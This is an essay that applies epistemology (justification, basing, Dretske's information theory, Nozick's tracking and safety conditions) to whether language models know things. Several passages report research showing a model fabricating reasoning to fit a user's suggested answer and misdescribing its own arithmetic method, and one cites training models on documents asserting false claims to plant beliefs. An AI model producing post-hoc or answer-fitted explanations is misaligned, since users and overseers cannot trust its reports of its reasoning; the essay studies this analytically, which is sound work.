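Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, identifies a weakness in the argument from blindsight. Smithies's evidence that blindsight patients are cautious and rational comes from real patients, but he stipulates that the patients in his argument have no beliefs about their own reliability. Real patients may be cautious because they think they are blind in the affected area, and this belief could cancel a justification they would otherwise have. Patients without that belief might believe what their unconscious vision indicated.

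In a review of Smithies's *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Howell suggests that Smithies underestimates zombies, which are physical duplicates of people that lack conscious experience. In people, seeing a cat affects thought differently from imagining one. The same would be true of a zombie, since it has states that do everything conscious experiences do in us. Howell asks why those states couldn't justify its beliefs. A language model is nothing like a physical duplicate of a person, so it isn't a zombie in this sense. But researchers could still apply his suggestion by looking for a difference between how a model treats information it has received and how it treats possibilities it has made up.

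### Knowledge without awareness

The oldest objection to requiring awareness is that small children and animals know things. A dog knows where its food bowl is, and a two-year-old learns a great deal from what adults say, but neither can assess its evidence. This is a serious problem for internalists who require reflection. Smithies answers it by requiring only conscious experience, and he argues that infants and animals can know things through it. Others say that the requirements are light enough for children to meet, or that children's beliefs are justified in a different sense from adults'.

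Forgotten evidence is harder for internalists to explain. Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. In one version, she read it in a reputable source, and in another, she got it from an obviously bad one. Her mental state is now the same in both. If internalists say that she is justified in both, forgetting a bad source has turned an unjustified belief into a justified one. If they say that she is justified only in the first, her justification depends on a past she can't recall, as externalists claim. Some internalists accept the first result and say that her seeming to remember that broccoli is healthy is now her evidence.

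A language model is in Sally's position for much of what it has learned in training, because training doesn't normally record which document led to which change in the weights. An internalist who requires a record of the source would have to deny most of a model's knowledge and much ordinary human knowledge too.

The last group of cases involves perception without consciousness. Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018), in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, discuss a patient known as P.S., who had no conscious experience of the left side of things after brain damage. Experimenters showed her drawings of two houses, one with its left side on fire. She said they were the same and that it was silly to ask which she would rather live in. When she had to choose, she picked the house that wasn't burning about 75–80% of the time. Berger and colleagues think she unconsciously saw the flames and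 that this justified an unconscious belief about the fire. Someone who shares Smithies's intuitions would say the information merely influenced her. The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that her perception of the flames was really unconscious.

Berger and colleagues also raise a dilemma. If consciousness is defined by its function, the leading theories of consciousness identify no function that would give it a special power to justify. If it isn't, it is a mystery why only conscious states should have that power. Smithies replies to the second half that conscious states are the ones people can always know they are in. But an externalist has no reason to accept that a justifying state must be knowable in this way, and Timothy Williamson argues that no state can always be known in this way.

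### What each side has to give up

| Case | Is the process reliable? | Could the believer find the support by reflection? | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Mr Truetemp | Yes | No | Unjustified |
| The demon's victims | No | Yes | Justified |
| Small children and dogs | Often | Probably not | They know things |
| Sally, who read a good source | Yes | Only that she seems to remember | Justified |

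No simple version of either theory matches the common verdict in every row. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires justification, and that justification requires support the believer could find by reflection, must deny that small children and dogs know things or argue that they can reflect. Smithies avoids this by requiring only conscious experience, but he has to deny that there is unconscious justification and that zombies know anything. A simple reliabilist must say that Norman is justified and that the demon's victims aren't. To avoid this, reliabilists have to give up the claim that reliability is enough or change what they mean by reliability.

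Some externalists separate knowledge from justification. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can be very accurate without any idea of how they do it, and some philosophers credit them with knowledge that isn't justified. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, says that internalists and externalists have both compromised so much that pluralism, which allows more than one kind of justification, has become a serious option. A pluralist might say that a model's belief is justified in the reliabilist's sense but not the internalist's, and would then have to say which sense knowledge requires.

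### Having reasons, stating them and being conscious of them

Discussions of language models often use "justification" for three different requirements: that the believer has reasons, that it can state them, and that it is conscious of them. Each can be present without the others. A chick sexer responds to visible features of the chick, so in an externalist's sense she has reasons for her answer, but she can't state them. A dog that sees its ball is presumably conscious of seeing it but can't state anything. Someone with a vivid feeling that his horse will win is conscious of the feeling, but the feeling is no reason to think the horse will win.

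When a person explains a belief well, the explanation is evidence that they have the reasons they state, because a good explanation is hard to give without them. A language model was trained on many explanations and can write one in support of almost anything, so its fluency is weaker evidence that it has the reasons it gives. Fluency by itself is no evidence that the model is conscious of those reasons.

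### Believing something because of the evidence

Arthur has good reasons to think his team will win and could probably recite them, but they aren't why he believes it. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation. A belief is based on evidence when the believer holds it because of that evidence, and most accounts treat this relation as at least partly causal. If someone has good evidence for a belief but doesn't base the belief on it, a justification is available but the belief itself is unjustified.

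A model could give a good justification that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Suppose it answers "Austin" and then explains that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin. The explanation is a good justification, but the model generated it after the answer, so it can't have produced the answer. It can only describe what did, and the description may be wrong. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model computes each later word from the text so far. But this doesn't show that the answer is based on the reasons the model wrote down.

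In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues from two sets of experiments that language models systematically lack the basing relation. In one set, a model chose settings for a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41% of the time. For example, it predicted that a change would speed up a program by making the processor fetch data from slower memory less often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the measure that was predicted to fall stayed at about 22.2%.

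In the other set, the model chose settings for training a neural network and could see detailed measurements of its progress. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its choices worked only 60% of the time. Once, it correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the process unstable, but its remedy failed and the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

These results show that good explanations and successful choices don't always go together, but they don't show that the basing relation is missing. A doctor who prescribes an effective drug because of a mistaken theory has still based the prescription on the theory. The model may likewise have chosen the compiler setting because it expected fewer accesses to slow memory. Chacón Sartori compared the explanations with how the programs behaved, but testing for basing would require comparing them with the model's internal processes.

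Freedman and Toni came closer to this when they compared models' choices with the reasons the models gave for them. The models were often wrong about which of their reasons mattered most, but the reasons they gave weren't random.

In the study that traced the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of activations estimated the size of the sum, another determined that it must end in 5, and together they led to 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method correctly justifies the answer, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. It had apparently learned how to explain addition from people's explanations, while developing its own method of adding.

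The same researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute, and told it that the user had got 4. It wrote a calculation that ended in 4. Its activations indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value for the cosine that would fit. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation the researchers found in its activations. The same model can therefore write either the reasoning that produced its answer or reasoning made to fit an answer, and the two look alike to a reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old, small model, so these cases don't show how often current models misdescribe themselves.

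Cappelen and Dever (2025) would resist drawing conclusions about a model's reasoning from its activations. In *Going Whole Hog*, they compare the model to a person who puts sentences together with quick shortcuts. They argue that if the rules of grammar have shaped and corrected those shortcuts, the speaker is following the rules, even if nobody looking inside her head would find her applying them. Similarly, one might say that Claude adds by carrying, because training shaped its shortcuts to agree with that method. This may be a reasonable way to decide which rule a thinker is following. But what a belief is based on depends on what produced it, and carrying the 1 did not help produce this one.

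Models sometimes report on their own states more successfully. When Anthropic's assistant said that it lacked information about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the cause of its reply was close to what it described. This self-knowledge is very limited and sometimes fails.

### Is an interpretable belief a justified one?

Fierro and colleagues adapt the traditional analysis of knowledge to language models. They credit it to Robert Nozick, although he is known for the rival view that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. They keep the conditions of truth and belief but replace justification with the requirement that the model, or its inference to the proposition, is partially interpretable. By this they mean that the model can provide a rationale, possibly with the help of some improvised method. In practice, a researcher would trace the belief to training text that clearly states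 it, or check a chain of reasoning that leads to it. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3 to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it listed the features of mammals and matched them to the animal. They concluded that it knew, by this definition, that platypuses are mammals, although it had failed their stricter test for knowledge as true belief.

The definition has the advantage that researchers can apply it, but it confuses being justified with being open to inspection. Anthropic's researchers can explain quite well why the assistant said that Michael Batkin plays chess. They had activated the features for a known answer, which shows that the assistant had no good reason to say so. If Batkin happened to play chess, and the assistant believed it, a lucky mistake would meet the third condition. A belief can also be justified without being open to inspection, since people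 had justified beliefs for thousands of years before anyone could interpret a brain.

Interpretation matters because of what it reveals, and the two procedures that Fierro and colleagues suggest don't reveal enough. Training text may state a proposition clearly and still be worthless as evidence, like the bad source Sally trusted. Fierro and colleagues say that the steps in a model's explanation need checking, and the steps in the platypus explanation were correct. But the addition example shows that checking whether the steps are true doesn't establish whether the model believed its answer because of them. A better third condition would require what researchers find to be a good reason for the belief and to have helped produce it.

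### A model's own kind of evidence

Cappelen and Dever reply to the objection that ChatGPT can't know anything because it has no senses, so no evidence, and so no justification. ChatGPT answers many questions correctly, and they think the obvious explanation is that it knows the answers, so a sceptic has to give a strong reason for doubting this. They also point out that it gives detailed reasons when asked. When asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, for example, it answered "Yes" and described the band's raw sound, its lyrics and the later bands it inspired. But elsewhere in the book they admit that the reasons a model states for its solution to a maths problem may have played no part in reaching it.

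If a user tells a model that her car is blue and later asks what colour it is, the model's evidence is what she said. It is harder to identify the model's evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever reject the simple answer that it was told this in its training text. When training began, the model didn't understand English, and nobody can be told something in a language they don't understand. Models also know things that weren't in the text and reject things that were.

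Cappelen and Dever propose instead that the model believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital because it is disposed to say so, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare this to grammar. English speakers can tell at once whether a string of words is grammatical, even if it is nonsense, usually without being able to explain why. Long exposure to the language gave them this ability, and their immediate impression is evidence about grammar. Training on text has given the model similar impressions about what to say. Cappelen and Dever suggest that these might be something like a sense that people don't have, which the model uses to look and see what the capital of Mongolia is. They put this forward tentatively and allow that such impressions may be evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

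The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks. English speakers' trained impressions of grammar could hardly all be wrong, because what counts as grammatical English depends largely on what they accept, whereas which city is the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what anyone is inclined to write. Smithies could add that a model of this kind is like the patient with super-blindsight, who finds himself believing things on the basis of information he isn't conscious of.

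The proposal also makes evidence too easy to have. If a disposition to say something is evidence for it, then the assistant that was disposed to say that Batkin plays chess had evidence that he does. Cappelen and Dever could reply that this evidence was misleading, like an optical illusion. But people trust their eyes despite illusions because eyesight is mostly right, and a model's dispositions would also have to be mostly right. This reply therefore seems to need the reliabilist's condition as well, and a model that met that condition could have justified beliefs without being able to say what justified them.

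## Can knowledge be defined as information that tracks the truth and guides action?

After Gettier's paper, several externalists asked how a belief has to be connected to the fact that makes it true, instead of what justifies it. Their answers can be combined into a functionalist account of knowledge. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it and what it does, not by what it is made of or how it feels. On this account, to know a fact is to be in a state that carries information about it, would have been different if the fact had been different, and is available to guide action. No single philosopher proposed all of this, and the parts don't fit together perfectly.

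### A causal link to the fact

*A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) starts from Gettier's second example. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and has been driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

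Goldman argued that Smith lacked knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing Smith's belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known. Goldman therefore proposed that a person knows a proposition exactly when the fact is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with their believing it. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and chains of causes that the person correctly reconstructs through good inferences.

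For example, someone sees solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, he knows that it happened. But if somebody removed that lava, and a century later a man who had never heard of the eruption spread other lava there to fake one, the observer doesn't know. His conclusion is still true and the evidence looks the same, but the eruption didn't cause his belief.

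Goldman also counts a common cause of the fact and the belief as a suitable connection, since nobody could know anything about the future if the fact had to cause the belief. If a man says on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he does, his intention caused both the trip and his listener's belief in it.

The theory requires less for knowledge than many versions of JTB do. Like Sally with her broccoli, someone may have forgotten where she read that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. On Goldman's view she still knows the date, because memory has preserved the connection between the fact and her belief. However, he required people who rely on inference to be right about how the evidence reached them. In one of his examples, a reporter files a true story, but the newspaper misprints it by adding a "not". A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes the truth. His belief is still causally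 connected to the fact, but it isn't knowledge because he wrongly assumes that the newspaper printed the story correctly.

The causal theory had two serious problems. Goldman allowed logical connections in the causal chain so that the theory could explain how people know general facts, such as that all men are mortal. *Inference to the Best Explanation* objects that any two states of affairs are logically connected, because both follow from their conjunction. If every such connection counted, all true belief would be knowledge. The theory therefore depends on which connections are appropriate, and Goldman deliberately left that list open.

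The other problem was the case of Henry, who looks at the one real barn among painted fronts. The barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, yet most people deny that he knows it is a barn. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gave up the causal requirement because of this case and proposed instead that a knower must be able to tell the actual situation apart from the relevant alternatives. If Sam recognises Judy in the street, but her identical twin Trudy might well have been there instead, he knows that it is Judy only if he wouldn't have mistaken Trudy for her.

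### Armstrong's thermometer

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong compared beliefs people don't infer from anything else to the readings of a thermometer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that such a belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through the laws of nature. A working thermometer reads 20 degrees only when the temperature is 20 degrees. A lucky true belief is like the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20, which is right when the room happens to be at that temperature but doesn't guarantee that it is.

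In the simplest cases, Goldman asked whether the fact had produced the belief, while Armstrong asked whether the belief guaranteed the fact, so that anyone who held it in those circumstances would have to be right. Either connection can hold without the believer being aware of it. The Information Philosopher's page *Hilary Kornblith* traces the word "externalism", in this sense, to Armstrong's book.

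### Dretske's definition of information

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises Dretske's 1981 book, which works out what a guarantee of this kind involves. Information, in his sense, exists whether or not anyone can use it. Tracks in the snow carried information about animals before anyone existed to read them. Information is also always true. Dretske thinks false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

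On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* exactly when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability that there is petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second part of the definition excludes anything that was already certain, because a signal can't inform anyone of it. Background knowledge can add to what a signal carries. If a chess player knows that a knight must be on one of two squares, the news that it isn't on the first carries the information that it is on the second.

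The probability must also reflect a lawful connection rather than a coincidence. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about a room across town that happens to be equally warm.

Dretske then defines perceptual knowledge as belief that the corresponding information causes or sustains. To show how information can cause a belief, he gives the example of a friend who has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that she has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have made you believe it, you don't know, even if she is at the door and knocked in the right way, because your belief did not depend on the pattern that carried the information.

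Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. They are easier to follow if we consider a lower threshold, 0.9.

- A signal might give one fact a probability of 0.91 and a second fact a probability of 0.91 as well. If the two are independent, the probability of both is only about 0.83. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together.
- Information should survive copying. If *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* should carry the information that *A*. But if each link only has to reach 0.91, the probability at the end of two links can fall to about 0.83, and after eight it can be below one half.
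- Any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and someone draws a ball without looking, the probability that it is red is 0.94. Nobody would say that they knew it was red.

### Learning from imperfect correlations

This standard is hard to meet for anything that learns from imperfect correlations, whether a child, an animal or a machine. If a source is right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes look exactly like its correct reports, each report has a 0.99 probability of being true, so none carries the information it seems to carry. Anyone who relies on this source alone doesn't know what it reports, even when it is right. A second, independent source of the same quality wouldn't be enough. If the two agree on a question with two answers that were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right rises to about 0.9999, which is still less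 than 1.

Dretske recognizes that his demand might seem to make knowledge impossible. He replies that signals always carry information relative to background conditions that people treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could break, or a prankster could tamper with it, but engineers ignore these possibilities when they work out what a sound instrument's reading indicates. Similarly, a refrigerator counts as empty although it is full of air. Dretske admits that the choice of which possibilities to exclude is partly pragmatic, and says that the same is true of the ordinary concept of knowledge.

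This reply works for remote possibilities, but not for errors that happen regularly. Nobody can treat a source's accuracy as fixed if it is wrong once in every hundred reports, and Henry can't ignore the painted fronts. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* describes a county with nine fronts and one real barn, where the probability that he is looking at a barn, given what he sees, is only 1/10.

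Even so, a learner with imperfect lessons can have some knowledge on Dretske's definition. Suppose a child's parents occasionally call a bat a bird. The child may still learn to recognise birds by a response that only birds trigger, and only what her response depends on now matters. Dretske also judges beliefs one at a time. A gullible man would believe you if you said there were three elephants in your garden, so his belief is no sign that they are there. But if he goes outside and sees them, he knows they are there.

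The strict standard also affects Dretske's theory of belief. He thinks a belief is about birds because learning gave a type of brain state the role of carrying information about birds. A child who then calls an aeroplane a bird has a false belief, because the state has failed in that role. If the lessons were so poor that no state ever carried the information, it is hard to say what the learner's beliefs would be about, let alone whether they were knowledge.

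Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske is wrong to require a probability of 1, but that this mistake needn't ruin his general plan. Anyone who lowers the threshold has to accept that knowledge can weaken as it passes between people. That may be realistic, since rumours become less trustworthy with each retelling, but it doesn't explain why nobody knows the colour of the ball.

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, use a much weaker notion of information. A state carries the information that something is so if the state makes it more probable. Imperfect learners have plenty of information in this sense. But a smell of burning can make a fire more probable when there isn't one, so this kind of information doesn't guarantee truth. Piccinini and Hetherington therefore add that a state must be grounded in the fact itself to be knowledge, and they leave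 others to explain what grounding is.

### Nozick's four conditions

Robert Nozick described the connection between belief and fact in terms of what a person would have believed if things had been different. He published the theory in *Philosophical Explanations* in 1981, and Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, is an abridged version. A person *S* knows that *p* exactly when

1. *p* is true;
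2. *S* believes that *p*;
3. if *p* weren't true, *S* wouldn't believe that *p*;
4. if *p* were true, *S* would believe that *p*.

Philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Nozick says that someone who meets all four tracks the truth.

Sensitivity concerns what would happen if *p* were false or, as many philosophers put it, what happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which *p* is false. A belief can be sensitive even if error is possible in other situations. Henry fails the test because, if he weren't looking at a barn, he would probably be looking at a painted front and believe it was a barn. He would pass if the only painted fronts were in another country.

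Nozick's fourth condition requires that *S* would also believe *p* in slightly different situations in which *p* was true, whereas the first two require only that *p* is true and that *S* believes it in the actual situation. He imagines a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to give him whatever beliefs they like. They happen to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. This belief is true, and it is sensitive, because he wouldn't have it if he weren't in the tank. But the scientists could just as easily have made him believe he was at home, so he doesn't know that he is in the tank.

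Nozick also uses the fourth condition to explain a case from Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, and then every news outlet falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and still believes the report. Nozick thinks the man doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have changed his mind if he had heard the denials.

The fourth condition may be too strict in other cases. A woman who glimpses a friend through a gap in a crowd might easily have missed him, but she still knows he is there.

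### The grandmother and her method

The four conditions, as they stand, give the wrong answer in one of Nozick's own examples, quoted in Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?*. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well, to spare her distress. She would therefore have believed he was well even if he hadn't been, so her belief isn't sensitive. But she obviously knows he is well, because she can see him.

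In the situation where she would have been wrong, she would have relied on her family's word instead of her eyes. The last two conditions therefore have to hold her method, *M*, constant:

3. if *p* weren't true and *S* used *M* to find out whether *p*, *S* wouldn't believe, through *M*, that *p*;
4. if *p* were true and *S* used *M* to find out whether *p*, *S* would believe, through *M*, that *p*.

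The second condition likewise becomes that *S* believes *p* through *M*. If the grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed, so she knows that he is well. But whether the conditions are met now depends on what counts as the same method. Looking closely in good light would have revealed an illness that a glance across a dark room would have missed. Reliabilists have the same difficulty when they choose which process's reliability to measure.

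This list does not include justification, so Fierro and colleagues were wrong to attribute the justified true belief analysis to Nozick. He uses a Gettier case to reject that analysis, then replaces justification with tracking.

### Doing without reasons

None of these theories requires a knower to think about her evidence. Dretske points out that someone who sees a half-full bottle of wine in good light doesn't need reasons or evidence to know that there is wine left. He wanted a definition that at least allowed a frog, a rat or his dog to know things without sophisticated reasoning. Goldman says even inference can happen without conscious thought. Someone who hears a fire engine may infer that there is a fire nearby without telling herself that one follows from the other.

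Leaving out justification also removes the usual source of Gettier cases. Smith can be justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford when Jones doesn't, but Dretske argues that nobody can have the information that Jones owns one unless he does.

A drawback of this definition is that Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, may know where the President is. Goldman had more or less accepted this in 1967, thirteen years before BonJour described Norman. He wrote that if conclusive evidence ever showed that physical facts caused some people's beliefs without the help of the senses, we might decide to call those beliefs knowledge, even if the people couldn't defend them. Reasons are still useful under this definition, because checking the evidence may track the truth better than relying on a first impression.

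### Information that guides action

Goldman, Armstrong, Dretske and Nozick focused mainly on how a belief depends on the facts. A functionalist also wants to know what the belief does. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree makes no use of them and doesn't know how old it is. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker addresses this by treating knowledge as information that is available to guide action.

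Piccinini and Hetherington argue that knowing that something is so is a kind of know-how. It is the ability to represent a fact, ground the representation in that fact, store traces of it, and use it to guide action when necessary. In animals, the brain does this by building models of the body and its surroundings. They cite a 2012 paper by Stalnaker as a sketch of their view.

On this view, Ben, the distracted driver in the candy-bar survey, can have known that the bridge was closed, because the information was still available to him even though it wasn't guiding him at that moment.

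Researchers can test whether a state guides action. Piccinini and Hetherington describe experiments in which neuroscientists disable or artificially produce a brain state and look for changes in how the animal or person deals with what the state represents. The swap of Texas for California in a language model was the same kind of test.

### Knowing something but not what follows from it

People extend their knowledge by deduction. Someone who knows that the meeting is on Tuesday, and knows that Tuesday is not Wednesday, seems to know that the meeting isn't on Wednesday. Philosophers call this principle closure under known entailment:

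if *S* knows that *p*, and *S* knows that *p* entails *q*, then *S* knows that *q*.

On Nozick's theory, a person can know one thing, know that it implies a second, and still not know the second. When Nozick is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, he knows that he is, because he wouldn't believe it if he were standing up or asleep in bed. He also knows that if he is sitting there, he isn't floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe he is in Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe that he wasn't, so his belief that he isn't in the tank is not sensitive, and he doesn't know it.

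Nozick regards this as an advantage. Sceptics argue that nobody knows they aren't in such a tank, and conclude that nobody knows where they are sitting. Nozick thinks the argument is so troubling because its premise is true, but he denies that the conclusion follows. He adds that any theory that requires belief to vary with the facts will probably break closure. Deduction guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but not that someone would have stopped believing the conclusion if it had been false.

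Dretske, who rejected closure before Nozick did, gets a similar result from his definition of information. If a signal gives *p* a probability of 1, it also gives a probability of 1 to everything that *p* entails. But the channel conditions already rule out being in a tank, so the probability of not being in one was 1 before any signal arrived, and no signal can carry the information that one isn't.

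Some people accept that result because the tank is so bizarre. Saul Kripke found an example whose result is harder to accept. Suppose that nobody can build a red front in Henry's county, and that he is looking at a real barn, which is red. If it weren't a red barn, he would be looking at something that wasn't red and wouldn't believe that it was a red barn, so that belief is sensitive. But if it weren't a barn, it might be a yellow front, and he would still believe that it was a barn, so that belief isn't sensitive. On Nozick's conditions, Henry knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn.

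*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a version of tracking meant to preserve closure. This version requires that the person's reasons for the belief would not have existed if the belief had been false. Henry meets this condition if his reason for thinking that he sees a barn is that he sees something red and barn-shaped, because no painted front there looks like that. The tank is harder to deal with, because if Nozick's reason is only that he seems to see a chair, he would have the same reason in the tank. He would lack it there only if his reason is that he actually sees the chair, and a sceptic will ask how he could tell actually seeing it from seeming to see it.

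### From sensitivity to safety

Many philosophers have replaced sensitivity with safety. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have all defended versions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one formulation as the requirement that *p* be true in all of the nearest worlds in which *S* believes it. The two conditions look like the same thought turned round:

- Sensitivity: if *p* were false, *S* wouldn't believe that *p*.
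- Safety: if *S* believed that *p*, *p* would be true.

The two statements require us to consider different situations. They would be equivalent if "if" had its ordinary logical meaning, but it doesn't in statements about what would have happened. To test whether Nozick's belief that he isn't in a tank is sensitive, we have to imagine him in one, however far-fetched that is. To test whether it is safe, we consider only situations that are much like the actual one and in which he has the belief. In all of these he is on Earth and the belief is true, so it is safe and he can know that he isn't in a tank.

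The safety condition saves closure in the tank case, but perhaps too easily. Nozick's point was that if he were in the tank, everything would seem the same to him, and safety doesn't change that. A defender of safety has to say that Nozick knows he isn't in a tank because he is lucky enough to live in a world where being in one is a remote possibility.

Safety alone doesn't determine the answer in the red barn case either, because, as with the grandmother, the answer depends on how Henry came to believe that he is looking at a barn. If he would call anything barn-shaped a barn, his belief isn't safe, because he could easily have been looking at a front. If he infers it from the fact that it is a red barn, it is safe.

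### Truths that could not have been false

All these conditions have trouble with mathematics. The number 91 is 7 × 13 in every possible situation, so the question of what someone would believe if it weren't has no sensible answer. On the usual theory of such conditionals, anything would be the case if something impossible were true, so every belief in a mathematical truth is automatically sensitive. It is also automatically safe, because a necessary truth is true in every situation in which anyone believes it.

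Nozick's fourth condition can still rule out some lucky guesses. A student who flips a coin to decide whether 91 is 7 × 13 might not have come to believe it, so he doesn't know it. But a student who believes every multiplication he is shown would believe this one whenever he saw it, so he seems to meet all four conditions, though he has no more idea than the first student whether it is correct.

Dretske's definition has the opposite problem, because it leaves no way to learn the truths of arithmetic. An event with probability P generates −log₂ P bits of information, so the throw of a die generates log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A truth of arithmetic has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives, so it generates −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, leaving no information for a signal to carry. Dretske avoids the problem by restricting his definition to matters that could have been otherwise. Goldman had likewise offered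 his causal theory only for empirical knowledge, and thought the traditional analysis was adequate for the rest.

A defender of safety can instead test a method on similar questions. The student who believes everything he is shown could easily have come to believe, falsely, that 89 is 7 × 13, while someone who does the multiplication would not. This gives the right answers, but safety is then no longer a property of one belief. It is much more like the general reliability of a method, and someone has to decide which questions are similar enough.

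### Does a thermostat know that the room is cold?

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating at, say, 18 degrees. While the thermostat works properly, the strip's position carries the information that the room has cooled to 18 degrees, because the strip would be in a different position if the room were warmer. The strip's position also controls what the thermostat does. If knowledge is only information that tracks the truth and guides action, a thermostat knows when a room is cold. Few people would accept that, so critics of the account conclude that knowledge requires something more.

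One could reply that a thermostat has no beliefs, which all four theories require, but a functionalist must still explain what a belief is without relying on consciousness. Dretske accepts that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have "the traces of mentality". He thinks people differ from them in how they process and use the information they receive.

Dretske holds that to form a belief, a creature must pick out one piece of information and discard the rest. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in it, your experience may contain the information that there are 28, but you won't believe it unless you count them. A machine that simply passed on everything it received wouldn't recognise anything. A thermostat meets Dretske's requirement, because it discards everything about the room except whether it is colder than 18 degrees.

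Dretske's other requirement, that a belief get its content from what the creature has learned, is more useful here. The thermostat's strip represents the temperature only because an engineer gave it that job. But learning can't be the whole difference, because a thermostat that adjusted its own switching point by trial and error would have learned something and would hardly be a better candidate for knowledge.

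A more promising requirement is that the information be available for many different uses. The thermostat's strip can only turn the heating on or off. A person who knows that the room is cold can close the window, fetch a jumper or warn a guest. If she also knows that the pipes may freeze, she can combine the two facts and call a plumber. If she likes the cold, she can leave everything as it is. Her response also depends on her other beliefs and desires, so knowing that the room is cold doesn't commit her to any single action.

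Piccinini and Hetherington add a related condition. The state must belong to a system of states whose structure corresponds to that of what they represent. At least some of these states must also be able to occur when what they represent isn't acting on the system. Memory is the clearest example. Another is the way the visual system fills in the blind spot, the small area of each eye's view from which it receives no signal. A simple thermostat can't represent how cold the room was yesterday, or how cold it would be with the window open.

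The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks knowledge requires more than reliable responses. He imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but he doubts that it knows anything is red, because he thinks that having the concept of red means being able to give and ask for reasons. This requirement would restore something like the justification that tracking and information theories leave out, and it would deny knowledge to dogs and small children. A functionalist could require only that the parrot also use the colour for other purposes, such as choosing ripe fruit or finding its way back to a red perch.

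Flexibility comes in degrees. A frog can use its information about flies for little except catching them, whereas a dog can use information about its ball to look for it, wait for it or bring it to someone. The frog is therefore closer to the thermostat than the dog is. If knowledge requires flexible use, either knowledge also comes in degrees or it requires a minimum of flexibility that nobody has yet specified.

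## Do the states of language models track the truth?

Nozick's third condition for knowing something is that you wouldn't believe it if it were false. For a language model, this could mean two things. The fact might have been different all along, in which case people would have written different text for the model to learn from. Or the fact might have changed after training ended, in which case the model would have learned from the same text. A model can satisfy the condition under one reading but not the other.

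### A capital that moved

Malabo was the capital of Equatorial Guinea from independence in 1968 until 2 January 2026. On that day a presidential decree moved the capital to Ciudad de la Paz, a planned city on the mainland, according to ArchDaily's *Equatorial Guinea Relocates Its Capital From Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz*. Suppose developers finished training a model in the summer of 2025, and when someone asked it for the capital that November, it answered "Malabo". That answer was still true.

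Now suppose that the capital had been Bata since 1968. Atlases, encyclopedias and news reports would have given Bata as the capital for 57 years. Training would have made "Bata" the probable answer, so the model wouldn't have answered "Malabo". On this reading, its state is sensitive to the fact. The model depends on many writers for this sensitivity, as most people do for their knowledge of distant capitals.

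Nobody can rerun history to check this, but researchers have tested part of the chain from fact to text to model. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents written as if a false claim were true, the models often came to treat the claim as true, which supports the link from text to model. The link from fact to text is stronger for some subjects than for others. Many people have a reason to notice and correct a mistake about a country's capital, but writers kept repeating the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A model that learned that claim from them would have learned it whether or not it was true.

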